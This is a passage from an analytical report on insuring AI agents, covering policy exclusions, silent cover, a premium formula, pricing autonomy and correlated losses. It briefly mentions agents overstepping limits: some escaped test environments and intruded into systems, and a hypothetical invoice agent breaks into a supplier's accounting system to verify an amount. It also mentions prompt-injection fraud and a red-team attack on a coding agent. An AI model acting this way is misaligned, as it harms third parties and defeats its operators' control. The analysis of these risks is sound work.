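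The most widely available exclusion comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add it to general liability policies. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. It hardly affects the invoice agent, because money sent to a fraudster doesn't normally fall into any of these categories. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a far broader exclusion for specialty policies. It applies to any use of AI and to what a company says about its AI, so an executive sued by investors for exaggerating the company's AI abilities would have no cover.

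Other insurers cover specific AI losses. Munich Re covers problems such as model underperformance, hallucination and bias. AXA XL has an endorsement for companies that build their own AI applications. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added an endorsement for AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes. Of these, Coalition's is probably the closest to the invoice agent's fraud risk, but it would not clearly cover the agent simply paying an invoice twice. Specialists such as Armilla and AIUC sell standalone AI policies. According to Trout and colleagues, these policies have limits of up to $50 million and are expensive and often narrow.

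Most insurers' policies neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude losses caused by AI agents. If a hidden instruction makes a company's invoice agent pay a fraudster, the company might claim on its cyber policy, but that policy may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and the attacker only sent an email. The company might instead claim on its crime policy, but that may require the fraudster to have deceived an employee. RAND concludes that this silence leaves cover possible but makes disputes more likely.

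*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and coded each pair as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed. It found that insurers are sorting AI risk by type of loss, with some focusing on models whose performance declines and others on hallucinations or deepfakes. The paper treats its count of covered threats as an upper bound, because it counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and the contract may differ.

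Exclusions seem to be spreading faster than cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, told Hinton so in November 2026, and *End Silent AI*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, also describes exclusions as the more common way to end silence about AI in policies. But nobody has published a good count. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but that figure covers all of its forms, and RAND has no data on how many insurers use its AI exclusion. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, which isn't the share of policies that exclude AI either.

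John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has criticised broad AI exclusions, saying that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Exclusions also make the risk harder to measure, because an insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to investigate them and so doesn't collect the claims data it would need to price them later.

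### How much cover is silent

Trout and colleagues write that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. They cite a fact sheet from the broker Aon, which employs three of the paper's co-authors, but don't explain how Aon calculated the figure or what it is a percentage of. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* instead presented the figure as a finding by AIUC.

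Silent cover's share of insurers' exposure depends on how exposure is measured. Suppose 950 companies have $10 million cyber policies that don't mention AI (silent cover), and 50 have $1 million AI policies. Silent cover makes up 95% of the policies and 99.5% of the maximum insurers could have to pay. Suppose also that each company expects its agents to cause $10,000 in losses a year, and that insurers end up paying a fifth of the losses under the silent policies and all of them under the AI policies. Silent cover then makes up only 79% of expected claims.

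Silent exposure also seems hard to measure well. Trout and colleagues quote a complaint that many insurers' portfolio managers "don't know how exposed they are" because they don't ask about AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out that the exposure is also spread over several types of policy, including professional indemnity, cyber and directors' liability. RAND inferred the size of its silent group by elimination. Most cover for agents probably is silent, but the 90% figure looks more like a rough judgement than a measurement.

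### New wording after the test escapes

The intrusions by AI agents that had escaped their test environments gave insurers another reason to look at their policies. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing eight executives and several analysts, that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. Their questions included whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker and who is liable when an AI system's actions cause a loss.

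Suppose the invoice agent can't confirm an amount, so it finds a way into a supplier's accounting system to check. The supplier shuts the system down for two days and sues the company. A cyber policy written for hackers and careless staff might not make clear whether it covers the claim, because the company wasn't hacked and its staff didn't break into the supplier's system.

Clearer wording helps by settling who pays, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how often losses will happen. It can also change an insurer's expected claims substantially without changing the risk. Policies usually apply a deductible to each loss and contain clauses on when several losses count as one. Suppose a fraudster gets an agent to make 40 payments of $500, and the deductible is $5,000. The insurer pays $15,000 if the payments count as one loss, but nothing if they count as 40, because each payment is below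 the deductible.

Trout and colleagues warn that these clauses are already contentious for losses that don't involve AI. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. For AI, they suggest that policies state explicitly what links losses together, for example whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as one loss.

### A premium formula for agents

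Trout and colleagues also propose a formula for the premium:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, and the others adjust it. The table applies the formula to the invoice agent without a clerk. It uses the earlier assumption of one successful $20,000 fraud a year, and the adjustments are invented.

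| Term | Invoice agent | What the number would mostly rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $20,000 per fraud | Claims data from similar losses without AI |
| Probability | 0.01% per invoice | Tests |
| Exposure | 10,000 invoices a year | Usage records |
| System factor | 0.8 | Judgement |
| Sector factor | 1.2 | Judgement, with some claims data |
| Accumulation loading | 1.25 | Judgement and scenarios |
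| Profit margin | 10% | The insurer's choice |

The expected loss is $20,000 and the premium is $26,667. The formula does not include expenses. If expenses take up another 25% of the premium, the premium rises to $36,923.

Insurers have the best data on **severity**. A stolen payment costs much the same whether an agent or an employee sent it, and insurers have many claims for payment fraud, data breaches and bad professional advice. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues would add red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find the worst thing it can be made to do. A test can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers achieved, so their claim that red teaming bounds the upper end of severity is too strong. For example, no attack on Claude Code's Auto Mode succeeded in 72 scenarios, but Rehberger afterwards designed one that did.

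The probability of a loss would come from performance evaluations, which test how often a system fails in the conditions it will face at work. Unlike claims records, these evaluations measure the current version of the customer's own system rather than an industry average. But to turn a test failure rate into a loss rate, someone has to estimate how often real work offers the same opportunity to fail. Trout and colleagues expect claims data to supply the probability eventually, but warn that the data will go out of date quickly.

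**Exposure** is how much the agent does. Insurers usually approximate it with revenue or company size. That would treat a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents the same as a firm of equal size that runs many customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer direct records of AI usage, as some car insurers record driving. Model providers already hold these data, so this is the easiest term to improve. Counting invoices or payments would be better than counting tokens, for the same reasons that affected the usage index.

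**The system factor** covers features, such as stronger defences against prompt injection, that should affect risk "even if their contribution to expected loss is hard to quantify precisely". Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and up to 25% in cyber insurance, but these are price reductions insurers were willing to offer and don't measure how much an agent's safeguards reduce losses.

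**The sector factor** accounts for the fines and lawsuits that mistakes can bring in finance but would not in a retail stockroom. Claims from each sector could help set it, although most of them would not involve agents.

These two factors could easily count something twice. If testers measured the system's failure rate with its defences in place, a further discount for those defences would make the premium too low. An extra charge for being a bank would make the premium too high if the severity estimate already came from claims against banks. An insurer has to check which features its tests and claims data already include.

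**The accumulation loading** is the part of the premium that covers accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues say this loading has the greatest uncertainty and that existing actuarial methods help least with it.

The report has 37 authors, including employees of Aon and the insurer QBE. The lead author, Trout, works for AIUC, and the formula would increase demand for the testing and certification that AIUC sells. The formula's structure is still reasonable, and most of it would look familiar to a cyber insurer. But Trout and colleagues present it as schematic and report no back-test.

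### Is autonomy priced?

Zhu calls autonomy a first-order rating variable and describes five levels of AI system: assistants that only write text, tools that need approval, agents that act alone, groups of agents, and agents that control physical equipment. Removing the clerk moves the invoice agent from the second level to the third. Zhu argues that insurers should ask what authority a company has given its agent, which approvals it requires, and which systems the agent can change.

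Trout and colleagues recommend similar questions, such as whether a system recommends actions or executes them, and how much human oversight it has. Ideally, they would also ask for override rates, which for the invoice agent would be how often the clerk rejects a payment. The insurer Chubb lists "agency" as one of six mechanisms that make AI losses more severe, correlated and uncertain.

None of this quantifies autonomy. Trout and colleagues account for it through the system factor in their pricing formula, but they don't suggest how much more an insurer should charge when a company removes human approval. Public filings are of limited help. RAND found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the part of the US market where insurers must file their rates. Insurers that sell such policies elsewhere may already charge more to cover payments made without human approval, but outsiders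 can't check this in a filing.

The correct factor could be very large, because removing a clerk who catches 90% of frauds multiplies fraud losses by ten. A typical cyber discount of up to 25% would be right only for a clerk who catches a quarter of frauds or less. But most policies also cover other losses, which makes the factor for the whole policy smaller. Suppose expected fraud claims are $2,000 a year with the clerk and $20,000 without, and the rest of the policy has expected claims of $50,000. Ignoring the deductible, the total rises from $52,000 to $70,000 without the clerk, so the right factor for the whole policy is about 1.35. An insurer that applied this factor to another company with more invoices or a better clerk would get the wrong price.

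Payment limits should also affect the premium. If payments to any new bank account are limited to $1,500 in total, the loss from a single fraud would never exceed a $5,000 deductible. The insurer should then charge almost nothing to cover this kind of fraud, even if it happens often.

If the premium doesn't depend on how autonomous the agent is, insurance can encourage companies to remove safeguards that are worth keeping. Suppose the clerk costs $15,000 a year and the policy pays the part of each fraud loss above $5,000.

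| | With the clerk | Without the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the clerk | $15,000 | $0 |
| Fraud losses the company pays | $500 | $5,000 |
| Fraud losses the insurer pays | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Total | $17,000 | $20,000 |

The clerk saves $3,000 a year overall, but the company is $10,500 better off without the clerk as long as its premium stays the same, a problem economists call moral hazard. A company with silent cover may already be in this position if its insurer would pay such a claim and never asked about approval.

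### When many policies suffer together

Accumulation risk could be especially large for AI agents because many companies' agents depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for business access to AI models.

Suppose that in most years customers' losses are unrelated, but that with probability q a shared failure affects every policy. For example, an update might make a widely used model much more likely to follow hidden instructions. With enough policies, the insurer can predict the average claim in an ordinary year very well, and also the average claim in a year with a shared failure. But selling more policies doesn't tell it which kind of year is coming. Xu and colleagues give the variance that remains, however many policies the insurer adds:

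remaining variance of the average claim = q × (1 − q) × (average in a shared-failure year − average in an ordinary year)²

Suppose q is 2%, and the average claim per policy is $1,000 in an ordinary year and $50,000 in a year with a shared failure. The remaining variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 49,000², or about 47 million, so the standard deviation is $6,860, more than three times the expected claim of $1,980. The table assumes that one company's claims have a standard deviation of $20,000 within either kind of year.

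| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average claim, if losses are unrelated | With a 2% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $7,146 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $6,863 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $6,860 |

Under this formula, an insurer can halve the standard deviation by halving the gap between bad and ordinary years, for instance with lower limits on what each policy pays. Halving the probability of a shared failure reduces the standard deviation by only 29%.

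Spreading customers over several models makes an insurer's losses less variable if the models fail independently. With customers split equally between three providers, each with a 2% chance of failure, the standard deviation falls to about $3,960. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because some attacks that work on one company's model also work on others.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. This would protect the insurer but could remove much of the cover the invoice company wants. The policy might pay if the agent misread a bank account number because the company had set it up badly, but would exclude the loss if the agent hallucinated the number. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to tell these cases apart without good logs.

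An insurer that keeps the risk has to hold capital for a bad year, which in the example is about $48,000 per policy beyond the expected claim. If investors want an extra 10% a year on this capital, that adds about $4,800 and brings the price before expenses to about $6,780. Halving the probability of a shared failure, q, from 2% to 1% would lower the price only to about $6,340, so the premium would be a poor measure of how likely a shared failure is.

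Insurers wouldn't learn much from claims either. With q at 2%, there is an 82% chance of no shared failure in ten years. If none occurred, the insurer would pay out only about 15% of its premiums in claims over that period, and competitors would be tempted to charge less.

Analysts have begun to list possible causes. RAND's list includes attacks that work on many AI systems, dependence on a common model, and "legal shock", in which a court ruling exposes many companies at once to lawsuits over a widespread practice. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the modelling company CyberCube, uses six families of events. These lists help insurers build scenarios, but someone still has to choose a value for q. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly.

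### Are AI agents insurable?

Insurers often judge new risks by the nine criteria of the Berliner framework, which include whether losses are random, whether their size is limited, and whether insurers know enough about their customers. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three of these criteria and strained five more in a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group. CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic failure, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or what they use them for. It accuses the industry of "regulating by withdrawal", since many businesses can't carry out activities that insurers won't cover.

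Rapid progress in AI agents makes the problem worse. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy and 64-fold in two years. Claims from two years ago would mostly concern agents used for much shorter tasks.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing liability policies already cover it without mentioning it. They also expect policies that explicitly cover AI to grow from "tiny bits" into a real market, as cyber insurance did. They put US cyber insurance at $16.6 billion. That is hard to reconcile with Munich Re's estimate, reported by Reuters, of nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025, but the cyber market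 is large by either figure.

The two sides disagree less than it appears. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* describes the Geneva Association's concerns as significant in the short term, while Abraham and Sharkey predict how the market will develop. Abraham and Sharkey also write about liability to other people, but much of what the invoice agent could lose is the company's own money, which liability insurance doesn't normally cover.

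The disagreement is clearer over silent cover, which Abraham and Sharkey treat as evidence that insurers can already carry AI risk. Trout and colleagues consider it a danger because insurers have collected no premium for that risk. Silent cover shows that insurers have coped with the AI claims they have had so far, but not that they could cope with many more, or with one failure that affects many policyholders at once.

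CSIS's claim that uninsured activities are effectively prohibited seems too strong for agents. Few companies had AI insurance in 2025, yet corporate spending on advanced AI grew by over 300% that year, according to an estimate that Trout and colleagues cite. Some companies may have assumed that their ordinary policies would cover AI losses, so clear exclusions could still slow them down.

More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed by the Geneva Association wanted insurance for generative AI risks. Trout and colleagues add that over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But an extra 10% may not be enough. A company that pays $30,000 a year for its insurance would pay $3,000 more, which would cover the invoice agent's expected fraud losses with the clerk ($2,000) but not without the clerk ($20,000).

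"Generative AI" is also too broad a category to call insurable or uninsurable as a whole. The invoice agent has a known maximum loss for each period because it has a payment limit and a narrow job, whereas a general assistant with access to everything does not. Insurers can fix much of the information problem by asking better questions, but prompt injection may be harder to fix. Leung and colleagues argue that agents with the lethal trifecta need better controls before they need insurance. The invoice agent has the trifecta, as did nearly all of the 100 agents that Adversa AI rated. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the only new obstacle to insurance.

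Trout and colleagues are more hopeful than CSIS and think cover with limits in the billions is achievable for agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They say nuclear insurers priced risk accurately in the 1970s with very little data, but with so few accidents, there is also little data to check those prices against. They note that the best quarter of large cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 29% over several years, which they attribute partly to choosing customers carefully and helping them with security. But they define the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest loss ratios, so even if all insurers were equally skilled, the luckiest quarter would beat the average every year.

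Cyber insurance grew even though its prices did not reflect the rise in ransomware, but it is only one precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that major construction projects stopped until the US government intervened. Insurers could withdraw cover for agents in the same way if a large failure hit many policyholders at once while premiums for AI cover are still small.
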